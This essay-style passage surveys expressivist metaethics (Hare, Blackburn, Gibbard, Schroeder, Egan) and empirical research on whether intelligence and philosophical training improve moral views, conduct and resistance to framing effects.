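Hare answered in 1970 that a conditional is a kind of rule that lets anyone who accepts the first part infer the second. He later added that a sentence can keep its imperative mood inside a conditional even when the speaker isn't endorsing it. This deals with the argument about stealing, but Hare offered no explicit account of sentences such as "Tom believes that stealing is wrong", which contain a moral sentence but no such rule.

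In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn suggested that the second premise expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of anyone who disapproves of stealing but doesn't disapprove of getting a little brother to steal. If she accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, she has the very combination she disapproves of. Crispin Wright and others objected that this makes her something like a hypocrite but doesn't show that she has contradicted herself. Someone who condemns lateness and arrives late also has a fault that isn't a logical one. Blackburn later proposed that accepting the second premise commits a person to either dropping her disapproval of stealing or extending it to getting a little brother to steal.

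Allan Gibbard's solution uses complete systems of norms, each of which settles what is forbidden in every situation. A moral judgement rules some of them out. For the two acts in the example, there are four possibilities:

| A system of norms that forbids | "Stealing is wrong" | "If stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| both acts | leaves it in | leaves it in |
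| only stealing | leaves it in | rules it out |
| only getting your brother to steal | rules it out | leaves it in |
| neither act | rules it out | leaves it in |

Only the first system is consistent with both premises, and it forbids getting your brother to steal, so the conclusion follows. Gibbard handles arguments that mix moral and factual premises by pairing each system of norms with a complete description of how the world might be. A factual premise rules out some of the descriptions.

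This gives the right answers, but critics ask what attitude a person has when she rules out a system of norms. In 1999 Nicholas Unwin pointed out a difficulty with the word "not". Maya might lack the belief that stealing is wrong, or believe that stealing is not wrong, or believe that not stealing is wrong. Expressivists can treat the first as a lack of disapproval of stealing and the third as disapproval of not stealing, which leaves no attitude for the second. They can add a further attitude, such as tolerance, but then they have to explain why tolerating an act contradicts disapproving of it. It isn't enough to say that the two attitudes clash, because the clash is what needs explaining.

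Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) offers one explanation of how moral judgements can contradict each other without moral facts. Suppose that thinking an act wrong is being in favour of blaming people for it. Thinking it not wrong can then be being in favour of *not* blaming them. These are the same attitude towards contradictory things, so they conflict just as two contradictory beliefs do. But Schroeder found that extending this approach to a whole language requires many further assumptions, including an unfamiliar account of ordinary factual belief, and he doubted that the result was true.

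Other philosophers say that moral sentences express beliefs as well as attitudes. In John Eriksson's version, which builds on Hare, someone who calls lying bad has in mind some feature that makes it bad, such as that it betrays trust. The logical relations between such beliefs can then explain why a moral argument is valid. But people often can't say what the feature is, and two people who call lying bad may have different features in mind. Several of these theories can explain why Geach's short argument is valid, so the dispute is now mainly about whether they can explain validity in general.

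### Moral truth and error for expressivists

In 1949 Blanshard described a rabbit that suffers for days in a trap, unseen. He objected that if emotivism is true, the rabbit's agony isn't bad until somebody disapproves of it. The objection is confused, because Stevenson's emotivism was a theory of what people are doing when they think the agony is bad. It didn't imply that their disapproval makes it bad.

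Blackburn builds on this answer. Suppose Maya says, "Factory farming would be wrong even if everyone approved of it." Blackburn takes this to be another moral judgement, though it sounds like realism. In his view, it expresses her disapproval of factory farming in all circumstances, including those in which people like it, and of anyone who would look to opinion polls instead of the animals to decide whether to condemn it. An expressivist who shares her attitudes can say the same thing and mean it.

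Blackburn treats truth in a similar way. On the minimalist theory of truth, to say "It is true that factory farming is wrong" is only to say that factory farming is wrong. Expressivists can then call moral judgements true without believing in special facts that make them true. He explains moral error by noting that people admire some ways of forming attitudes more than others. Maya may think it better to be informed, imaginative and sympathetic than ignorant, dull and callous. When she says she might be wrong about fish, she is worrying that her attitude wouldn't survive such improvements in herself. People rely on some of their values to judge what counts as an improvement, but they can examine those values in turn.

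According to Gibbard's norm-expressivism, set out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), to call an act or a feeling rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. To call an act wrong is roughly to say that it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. So if Maya says that factory farming is wrong, she is expressing her acceptance of norms about guilt and anger.

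People also have norms about which norms to accept. Maya might accept a norm against letting one's salary influence one's views on farming, and by that standard a poultry industry executive may be reasoning badly even if he is content. She can also treat a norm as binding on people who reject it. If Tom says that his own norms allow the sheds, she need not agree that the sheds are acceptable "for him". Gibbard thought that people trying to live together have good reason to discuss their norms and be open to influence. His later book *Thinking How to Live* (2003) compares moral judgements to plans for situations that a person may never face, so Maya can have a view about what to do in a poultry farmer's position.

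### Egan's objection and the resemblance to realism

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that Blackburn's account can't allow for the deepest kind of moral error. Suppose Maya thinks it is acceptable to eat fish, and no change she would regard as an improvement would lead her to give up this belief. Egan calls such a belief stable. On Blackburn's account, for Maya to think she is wrong is for her to think that some improvement would change her mind. No improvement would, so it seems that she can't be mistaken.

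Even if Tom's low opinion of pigs is stable by his standards, Maya can still call it wrong by hers. Egan concludes that the theory gives each of us a guarantee against fundamental error that we deny to everyone else. Maya could know she was safe from this kind of error before examining any of her beliefs.

Blackburn replied that Egan had misread him. He was explaining what people do when they *judge* that someone is in error, not defining error. On his account, Maya can admit that the changes she is disposed to welcome may not be real improvements. Sebastian Köhler (2015) argues that the objection still applies, because Blackburn must say what Maya is thinking when she suspects a mistake that no improvement she could recognise would reveal. If he says only that a better outlook would reveal it, he must explain what it means for her to think that outlook is better.

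Bob Beddor (2020) proposes instead that when Maya says "I might be wrong", she expresses uncertainty about a moral question. This looks promising, since she can be uncertain about her stable beliefs too, but expressivists then have to distinguish how sure she is from how strongly she disapproves. She may be certain that jumping a queue is wrong but hardly mind it. She may also be very unsure whether eating fish is wrong, but think it is terrible if it is wrong. Realists can easily explain this as different degrees of belief about how bad something is, whereas expressivists must find two separate dimensions in an attitude.

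If these replies succeed, expressivists can speak of moral truths, moral beliefs and errors that nobody may ever discover, and it is hard to see what they deny that realists affirm. James Dreier named this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. He suggested that the two views still differ in how they explain moral thought. Realists explain what it is to believe that cruelty is wrong by mentioning a moral property that the belief is about, while expressivists describe attitudes or plans without mentioning such a property.

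Street argued in 2011 that her Darwinian dilemma also applies to quasi-realists. If they say that some things would be wrong whatever anyone valued, they must explain, as realists must, how our evolved attitudes came to be the right ones. Blackburn and Gibbard can answer that selection gave us some attitudes we have reason to endorse, such as care for our children. That answer relies on the attitudes it defends, as Enoch's appeal to the goodness of survival did, so quasi-realism and realism are alike in this respect.

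### What better reasoning can improve

On all these theories, intelligence can still help with facts and consistency. According to Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), a decision to act draws on a principle and a statement of what one would be doing. Better reasoning can correct that statement. It can also show someone that she, like Ben, has applied to another person a principle she won't accept for herself.

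Hare's argument, like Firth's ideal observer theory, requires imagination and impartiality, which intelligence may not supply. The argument works only if Ben can picture prison vividly enough to know that he would hate it. Impartiality matters to a person only if she already values it or wants to use moral words in Hare's way.

People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Suppose Maya and Tom spend a day in a pig shed and both come out distressed. Maya thinks that seeing suffering up close helps people judge it, so she trusts her new feelings and gives up pork. Tom thinks that such experiences distort judgement, as gruesome photographs can distort a jury's, so he waits a week for his feelings to settle and then goes back to eating pork. Each follows a standard that many sensible people accept. More intelligence might only make each of them apply their own standard more consistently.

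They could then argue about the standards, and sometimes this would help. If Tom admitted that he trusts his feelings when he visits a sick friend, he would have to explain why he distrusts them in the shed. But he could give an explanation that fits the rest of his values. A quasi-realist who agrees with Maya can still say that Tom is wrong and that a better person would see it, though she can't promise that reasoning would change his mind. A quasi-realist who agrees with Tom could say the same about Maya.

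### Arguments that do not move every mind

*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, maintains that even the best argument on any subject would leave some possible minds unmoved. If so, this is not a weakness peculiar to moral arguments. A mind is a physical system, so if one mind agrees with an argument, someone could build an almost identical mind that disagrees. Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. An engineer could install a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts.

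Yudkowsky's own comparisons are with the colour of the sky and with predictions. Suppose we draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's standard rule for estimating probabilities gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball will be red. Yudkowsky points out that another reasoner could follow the laws of probability just as faithfully and answer 2/7, because it started with different assumptions. For example, it might have assumed that the barrel began with six balls of each colour and that nobody puts balls back, which would leave two red and five white.

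The point extends to arithmetic. We could build a machine that follows a proof up to the last line and then prints the opposite of the conclusion, but this wouldn't refute the theorem. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, the tortoise accepts an argument's premises but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from the others, and the tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion. A reasoner has to be disposed to make some inferences before any argument can persuade it.

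So the fact that Caligula would be unmoved by an argument against torture doesn't show that the argument is bad or that its conclusion is untrue. Anyone who dismisses morality because some possible mind would reject it should dismiss arithmetic on the same grounds. The essay also doesn't refute Smith, who expected fully rational people to agree and made no claim about all the minds an engineer could build.

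But the comparison does not show that moral arguments are as good as mathematical ones. Bad arguments also fail to persuade some minds. An astrologer could use Yudkowsky's point to defend her horoscopes, and Caligula could use it to defend his principles, since our refusal to accept them doesn't refute them. We need some other reason to think that an argument is sound. We can open the barrel and count, and the machine that prints the wrong answer will soon fail at other tasks that depend on adding, but moral arguments have no comparable check.

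Yudkowsky was writing mainly against the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would work out the true morality without being designed to. One reader, who leaned towards moral realism, suggested giving an AI a lot of information about what people think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would use to make that judgement, and where the code had come from. The reader replied that if we already knew that, the machine wouldn't be more intelligent than we are. The reader has a point, since people often build programs whose answers they can't predict, such as chess programs that beat their designers, but the designers of a chess program can specify what counts as winning.

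## Studies of intelligence, moral views and moral conduct

Researchers can test whether people who do well on intelligence tests hold different moral views from people who do badly, and whether they behave differently. They can't mark the views themselves right or wrong, because there is no agreed standard for doing so. Nearly all of this research is correlational. Researchers measure intelligence and something else in the same people, then calculate how closely the two are related, often on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation.

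### Liberal attitudes and college

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) studied 7,070 people from a representative sample of the British population born in 1970. They took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their social attitudes at 30. People who opposed racism also tended to support working women, hold liberal social views and trust the democratic political system, so the researchers treated these attitudes as signs of a single underlying trait. Children with higher test scores tended to show more of this trait at 30, and the researchers call the association strong. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the association, but the social class of people's jobs accounted for none.

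The attitudes can't have caused the test scores, because the tests came first. But parents could have influenced both. A couple who filled the house with books and talked about racism at dinner might raise a child who did well on the tests and later held liberal views, even if the child's intelligence had no effect on those views.

The word "enlightened" in the title is a moral judgement that the data can't establish. Few readers will object to applying it to people who oppose racism. But whether it is enlightened to trust the political system depends on whether the system deserves trust, and many religious conservatives would say that the liberal social views are mistaken and could describe the same adults as "permissive" instead.

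Later research suggests that intelligence may have little effect on these attitudes without higher education. Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (*Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, 2024) followed 2,769 young people from families in a Minnesota twin study. The questionnaire covered matters such as obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children (Petrova, *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, 2026). At 17, the participants' intelligence was unrelated to their answers, and those who later went to a four-year university were slightly more traditional than the rest. Between 17 and 29, those who went to college became less traditional, and the most intelligent changed most. Those who never went became slightly more traditional, and their intelligence made no measurable difference to how their views changed.

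The British link between intelligence and liberal views doesn't show that intelligence by itself leads people to those views, even though the link remains after researchers control for education. Controlling for education means comparing people who have the same qualifications. If intelligence goes with liberal views only among graduates, researchers will still find a link on average, because their sample includes graduates.

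One explanation is that intelligent people still need someone to teach them moral principles. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, uses the term "mindware" for the rules and principles that people learn to think with. In its medical example, 2 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test wrongly gives a positive result to 5 per cent of healthy people. About 500 healthy people will test positive along with the two who are ill, so someone who tests positive probably doesn't have the disease. Most people get this wrong until they learn to ask how common the disease is. Moral principles, such as the principle that an equal share isn't always a fair share, might work in the same way. A bright 17-year-old could be quick to apply such a principle once she had learned it.

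But the review also warns that mindware can be faulty, and a bright student will presumably learn a bad principle as quickly as a good one. Isen and colleagues also considered another explanation: progressive views carry prestige at universities, and intelligent students are better at noticing what carries prestige. Researchers could test these explanations at colleges that teach traditional values. If the brightest students there also became less traditional, their teachers' values could hardly be the reason. If they became more traditional, that would suggest intelligence helps students pick up the local outlook.

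Even the effect of college is uncertain, because students choose whether and where to go. People who skip college also tend to marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional regardless of their intelligence.

### Values and dilemmas

Other studies measure how much people care about broad values such as kindness and loyalty. Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty gave intelligence tests and a values questionnaire to 15,522 Australian adults. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that people with higher scores put more weight on independence, on helping others, and on understanding and tolerance. They put less weight on security, tradition and conformity, though all the associations were weak.

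They also came mostly from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary, built up through experience and schooling. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was not linked to valuing help for others or to tolerance. This counts against the idea that better reasoning makes people kinder, since fluid intelligence is the closer of the two to pure reasoning ability. It fits better with the idea that people learn these values, at college or elsewhere.

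Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2025) seem to have found the opposite in Britain. They used a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on six kinds of intuition, or foundations: care, equality, proportionality (giving people what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They ran two studies, with 463 and 857 participants, and stated their hypotheses for the second in advance. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, they tested four predictions: that higher intelligence would make no difference, strengthen every foundation, strengthen care and equality but weaken the others, or weaken all six. Both studies supported the last prediction, for men and women alike, although the associations were modest.

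The more intelligent Australians seemed kinder than average and the more intelligent Britons less kind, but this difference may come from the questionnaires. Researchers who use the Australian method commonly compare each of a person's ratings with her own average, which shows which values she puts first. Someone who gives middling ratings to everything will score low on all six moral foundations, but she may still put care above loyalty.

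People may also give low ratings for reasons other than caring less. Maya might give three out of five to the statement that everyone should feel compassion for anyone who suffers, because she has thought of exceptions. Less able participants might agree more readily with whatever a questionnaire says. Zakharin and Bates have therefore not shown that intelligent people are callous. But their results are a problem for anyone who cites weak support for authority and purity as a sign of moral insight, because the same people also gave weaker support to care and equality, which few would call insight.

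Broad values may not predict what people think about a particular case. In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several lives by killing or harming one person. According to a well-known theory, people reject the sacrifice because of a quick emotional reaction and accept it after deliberate reasoning. If so, we might expect more intelligent people to accept it more often.

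In three studies with 675 people in total, Bostyn and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and support for the sacrifice. They measured intelligence with a 12-minute test of logic problems for Belgian students and a short vocabulary test for North American adults. A further analysis favoured no link over a positive link by about 7 to 1. However, the odds ranged from under 3 to nearly 200 depending on the assumptions, and the studies differed a good deal. Intelligence was also unrelated to disapproval of doing harm in a good cause.

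Some earlier studies found that people inclined to think things over accept the sacrifice more often. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that this depends on willingness to think rather than ability, perhaps because people who take longer give their first shock time to fade. They add that the arithmetic in these dilemmas is easy, and that the difficulty lies in weighing one moral rule against another. Tom and Maya face the same kind of difficulty when they weigh cheap food against a pig's suffering. The result is therefore some evidence that intelligence doesn't push people towards one way of weighing moral considerations, though only in imaginary cases with known outcomes. The researchers allow that intelligence might still affect how impartially people treat strangers, which is closer to what Sidgwick and Singer had in mind.

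### Tests of moral reasoning

Some psychologists score people's moral reasoning. The best-known test is the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. It presents dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs, and lists considerations that might bear on each one. People score highly if they rank considerations about rights and fair social arrangements above those about punishment, approval or obeying the law, whatever decision they reach.

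The considerations in the test are short, abstract sentences, and someone who reads poorly may not see which of them states a principle. So we should expect scores to rise with verbal ability, and they do. After testing gifted adolescents, Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued in 1995 that verbal ability could explain the adolescents' high scores. Stephen Thoma, Rest and others replied in 1999 that the test also measures something that verbal ability doesn't capture. If Sanders and her colleagues are right, intelligence correlates with scores on the test mainly because both are measured through verbal skill.

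Even if Rest and his colleagues are right, the scoring relies on a view about which reasons are best. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, describe a study of trainee priests and ministers who took the test. They typically recognised the more sophisticated arguments, but some set them aside in favour of obedience to God. Those who did so lost marks, though they may have given the better answer if God exists and has told them what to do.

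The scores are somewhat related to conduct. McAuliffe and McCullough report that people with higher scores are more likely to volunteer or enter a helping profession, and that criminal offenders score lower than other people. They think lower general intelligence and difficulty understanding what others feel probably explain part of the offenders' lower scores.

### Giving, voting and trust

Surveys and tests depend on what people say about themselves, but Swedish government records show what people did. Elinder and Erixson (2025) used records on 1.2 million people in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*. Nearly all were men who had taken intelligence tests for compulsory military service at 18 or 19. Higher scores led to more attractive postings, so the men had a reason to try hard on the tests.

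The researchers then looked at prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, when most of the men were middle-aged. They checked who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a charity in a single gift, who had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whose household had a car that could run on electricity, ethanol, biodiesel or natural gas. The figures below come from Elinder and Erixson's 2023 working paper, except those in the first column, which were calculated from its results. One standard deviation of intelligence is about 15 IQ points.

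| Behaviour | Share of men who did it | Increase per standard deviation, all men | Same increase, comparing twin brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | about 17% | 7.1 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| Voted | about 43% | 12.8 percentage points | 4.8 percentage points |
| Had a greener car | about 12% | 1.7 percentage points | similar, but less certain |

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the published results as increases of 40, 31 and 14 per cent. These are relative increases, so they sound larger than the absolute differences. If the number of men who give to charity rises from 17 in 100 to 24 in 100, that is an increase of about 40 per cent, but 76 in 100 of the more intelligent men still have no recorded donations.

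The last column accounts for upbringing by comparing twin brothers. Intelligent men often have intelligent parents, who may also have taught them to vote and give to charity. Twins grow up with the same parents and usually go to the same school, so these can't explain why the brother with the higher score gives more often. According to *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers compared 5,786 pairs in the published version and concluded that background explained about half of the original association. The remaining association for cars could have been due to chance. Education explained some of the rest, but income did not.

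This is the best evidence that more intelligent people behave more generously. It doesn't prove that intelligence is the cause, because twins can differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, one twin may have been seriously ill as a child, and most twins are not genetically identical. *Learning to give*, which studied siblings in Wisconsin, reports that both genes and shared upbringing contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour.

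The records also leave out a lot of kindness. They include a gift only if the donor gave the charity an identity number, which was needed for a tax reduction. They don't include cash put in a collecting tin, or help such as driving a neighbour to hospital every week. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may help just as much in ways the records don't show. They also matched test scores to a survey of 581 men, in which intelligence one standard deviation higher was associated with altruism 0.15 of a standard deviation higher, but this measure of altruism relied on the men's descriptions of themselves.

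Laboratory games give everyone the same chance to share money with a stranger or contribute to a common fund, which might make them a fairer test. Elinder and Erixson's review of these experiments found no consistent pattern. More intelligent people gave less in some experiments and more in others, and in a few there was no difference.

Calling these acts prosocial also involves a moral judgement, though a fairly uncontroversial one. Voting counts as benefiting others whether a man voted to increase foreign aid or to abolish it. Nobody asked the men why they gave or voted, so we can't tell from the records whether better moral beliefs were the reason. Tom could be recorded as a regular food bank donor and still buy the cheapest chicken in the shop.

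Another British study suggests that the effect of intelligence on trust depends on a person's childhood circumstances. Chris Dawson analysed data on more than 24,000 people. The University of Bath reports that people with higher cognitive ability were more trusting of others, but that the link was only about half as strong among those who had grown up with disadvantages such as parents without work or with few qualifications. Disadvantaged children also tended to have lower cognitive scores and less trust as adults, and PsyPost reports that this remained true after Dawson accounted for age, sex and household income.

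Dawson suggests that intelligent children in stable surroundings learn that trusting people usually turns out well, and that children in harsher surroundings have fewer chances to learn this. If he is right, intelligence helps people predict how others are likely to treat them. A clever girl whose neighbours cheat her may be right not to trust them, and it would be odd to call her morally worse than a clever girl from a safer street.

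### Disagreement between equals

These studies bear on an argument that moral knowledge is scarce or impossible because people disagree so much about morality:

1. On many moral questions, people disagree with their epistemic peers, meaning people who are equally well placed to find the truth.
2. Someone who learns that a peer disagrees with her, and has no independent reason to think that the peer is the one who made a mistake, should not be confident that she is right.
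3. So on those questions, people don't have moral knowledge.

If Maya and Tom both know all about pigs, have thought equally hard and still disagree, neither seems entitled to be sure. The argument implies only that neither of them knows the truth about factory farming. There can still be a truth, just as there is a fact about who committed a murder when two equally good detectives disagree.

Maya might challenge the second premise by saying that her reasons for condemning factory farming are as good after meeting Tom as before. But if two people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, neither should insist on their own total without checking, and a defender of the argument will ask why morality should be different.

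McAuliffe and McCullough dispute the first premise in a commentary on a book by the philosopher Joshua May. May accepts that disagreement between peers can undermine a claim to moral knowledge, but thinks it is hard to tell in practice who is a peer. McAuliffe and McCullough reply that much moral disagreement is not between peers, because some people reason better than others.

They describe how much even a simple moral judgement involves. To decide whether someone has done wrong, a person must work out whether anyone was or could have been hurt, whether somebody intended the harm, and whether the motive was selfish. This requires empathy, an understanding of other minds and accurate beliefs about what usually follows from such acts. She must also ask whether she would judge the act the same way if different people were involved, and keep her own interests from distorting the answer. Someone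 who does one of these things badly is not the peer of someone who does them all well.

McAuliffe and McCullough cite evidence that intelligence makes a difference to moral judgement. For example, more intelligent people are more likely to support same-sex marriage, and Deary, Batty and Gale found that children with high intelligence scores grew up to be less racist. More intelligent people are also better at distinguishing moral wrongs, which hurt others, from breaches of convention, which would be harmless in another culture. McAuliffe and McCullough conclude that sceptics about moral knowledge now have to show that moral disagreement has causes other than poor reasoning.

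The reply is convincing about some disputes. May gives the example of a person who opposes same-sex marriage because he thinks it will undermine social stability. If that belief is false, someone who has studied the evidence is better placed to judge than he is. Tom's belief that pigs feel very little is similar.

But intelligence explains less of the disagreement than McAuliffe and McCullough suggest. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with a moral attitude, it accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in that attitude. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would score higher on that attitude about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the Swedish survey, the association between intelligence and altruism was weaker still. McAuliffe and McCullough could reply that education, empathy and a habit of reflection add to the effect of intelligence, but they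 would need to show how much all four explain together.

Some other results don't fit the reply well. The Minnesota teenagers' intelligence was unrelated to their views before college. *Does social intolerance vary according to cognitive styles, genetic cognitive capacity, or education?* used 15 years of data on up to 1,679 people from a Finnish study. It found that neither their performance on cognitive tests nor their genetic potential for high ability was related to social intolerance, which counts against McAuliffe and McCullough. But it also found that inflexible people were more intolerant, which supports them, since they count rigid thinking as poor reasoning.

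McAuliffe and McCullough also cite a finding that complicates their case. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford reported in 2016 that more intelligent people are more prejudiced against groups such as Christians, corporations and the military. Since other studies link intelligence to less racism, intelligence may be a better predictor of which groups people dislike than of whether they are prejudiced. McAuliffe and McCullough attribute the prejudice against conservative groups to motivated reasoning.

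This may well be true. But McAuliffe and McCullough treat it as a result of good reasoning when intelligent people support same-sex marriage, and as a misuse of intelligence when intelligent people dislike Christians. They can't tell from the correlations which attitude comes from good reasoning and which from misuse. They could say that it is a mistake to judge anyone by a stereotype. That standard is reasonable, but it comes from thinking about prejudice, not from the test scores.

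Their use of the distinction between morality and convention has the same problem. They say that people who regard disrespect for authority or offences against purity as wrong in themselves have partly failed to make the distinction. But a devout Hindu who thinks it is wrong to eat beef may fully understand the distinction and draw the line elsewhere. To count this as a mistake in reasoning, a researcher must first decide that only harm to others matters morally, which people disagree about.

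If intelligence leads people towards moral truth, it should move their views in much the same direction in every society, at least where they have access to the same facts. If intelligent people mainly learn what educated people around them think, the direction should vary from place to place. Most of the studies described here took place in rich Western countries with liberal universities, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

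Even if more and less intelligent people differ in their moral views, the most able still disagree with each other. Academic philosophers, who are used to careful argument, remain divided about eating meat. The first premise is true as long as some cases like this exist.

McAuliffe and McCullough warn against deciding a moral question by counting how many educated people take each side. They say we have to examine each side's reasons and evidence to find out who is whose peer. If Maya has a higher IQ than Tom, she may be more likely to have the facts right, but she would still have to show him where he went wrong.

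## Studies of moral philosophers and other skilled reasoners

Few of the Swedish conscripts or Minnesota teenagers had studied moral philosophy. If good reasoning improves moral judgement, the improvement should be easier to see in people who reason about morality for a living. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites evidence that philosophers do unusually well on short maths problems where the obvious answer is wrong, so they seem to be skilled reasoners in general.

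Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, but they can still detect mistakes by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions. If philosophers approve of an act when they read about it first and condemn it when they read about it second, some of them are wrong, whichever answer is right.

### The order and wording of dilemmas

The best-known test uses two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people are more willing to accept diverting the boxcar than pushing the hiker. The usual philosophical explanation is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side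 effect of achieving it.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave dilemmas of this kind to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch just as harshly, while those who read Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned Push. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other two groups.

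The order in which philosophers read the cases also seemed to affect their principles. In the blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who read Switch first went on to endorse double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70 per cent against 28. Specialists did no better, with figures of 62 and 29 per cent among people with a doctorate and a background in ethics. Schwitzgebel suspects that philosophers' skill in such cases lies partly in finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

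The 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer as the rest.

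Among all participants, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when it came second. Neither training in philosophy nor the instruction to reflect detectably changed the size of this shift. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas, or who said they already had a stable opinion about them, shifted no less. Professors who specialised in ethics shifted more than other philosophers, though this could have been chance.

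The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

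These answers could be defended if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than it looks, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that they did. If they had, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario, but answers there shifted towards the ones the first wording had encouraged. Experts on framing would also presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

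Other skilled reasoners share this weakness with philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which the wording of the disease problem affected intelligence analysts more than it affected college students.

### Which findings have held up

The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015. Philosophers endorsed double effect at nearly the same rate whichever case came first (59 per cent after Switch, 62 per cent otherwise). The 2012 result may have been a fluke, or it may depend on details of the questionnaire. Only 66 philosophers who didn't already know about this research took a version close to the original, which was too few to tell which.

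Another finding has less support. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, reported that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a scenario was about themselves or somebody else. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested for this effect and four others in a preregistered study. They found no sign of it in moral philosophers or laypeople, and think it probably doesn't exist.

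Their other results were mixed. In one scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say that Carl should make the noise when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings. But the wording of a disease-type problem did sway them, and across all five scenarios their answers did not shift significantly less than the laypeople's.

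Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have a real advantage in some cases. But in the comments, Wiegmann acknowledged that the advantage in the shark case would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running several tests. The researchers also point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone where philosophers would do better. A philosopher who feels sure that wording hasn't influenced her therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

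### How much this counts against expertise

Defenders of moral expertise can say that the order effects are modest. A rise from 24 to 45 per cent is compatible with about four people in five giving the same answer in either order. Order also affects judgements about what people see, and people still trust their eyesight. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that moral judgements are worthless. The defence is weaker for wording effects, since a change of phrase moved 47 per cent of philosophers from one programme to the other.

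They can also say that expertise lies in building theories, which takes years and a lot of criticism from colleagues, so a verdict given in a minute is a poor test of it. The steady support for double effect in 2015 fits this reply. But philosophers often test their theories against verdicts on cases like Push. If those verdicts depend on which case came to mind first, the theories may be mistaken too.

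According to *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021), the dominant view is that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. The paper rejects this view as inconsistent because the two abilities are closely connected. That seems right, since a person who understands why a practice is wrong should usually be better at recognising other practices that are wrong for the same reason. But the connection also means that evidence that philosophers' verdicts are unsteady is some reason to doubt how well they understand the cases.

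A third reply is that stable judgments can still be false. Tom could give a pig's suffering the same low weight every day, however anyone phrased the question, and still be wrong. These experiments detect random error, the noise in the earlier illustration, because chance decided which version each person read. They would miss a bias that everyone shared. Philosophical training could therefore still reduce shared moral biases, although nothing in these studies suggests that it does.

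The 2015 comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of intelligence, because most of the other academics had doctorates too. It tested what philosophy adds to an able mind. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who expects intelligent people to reason their way past biases that evolution gave them. Many of these philosophers had studied the effect of wording, and the researchers had invited half of them to think of other ways to describe the case. If that didn't remove a bias they could name, one that nobody has noticed will presumably be harder to remove.

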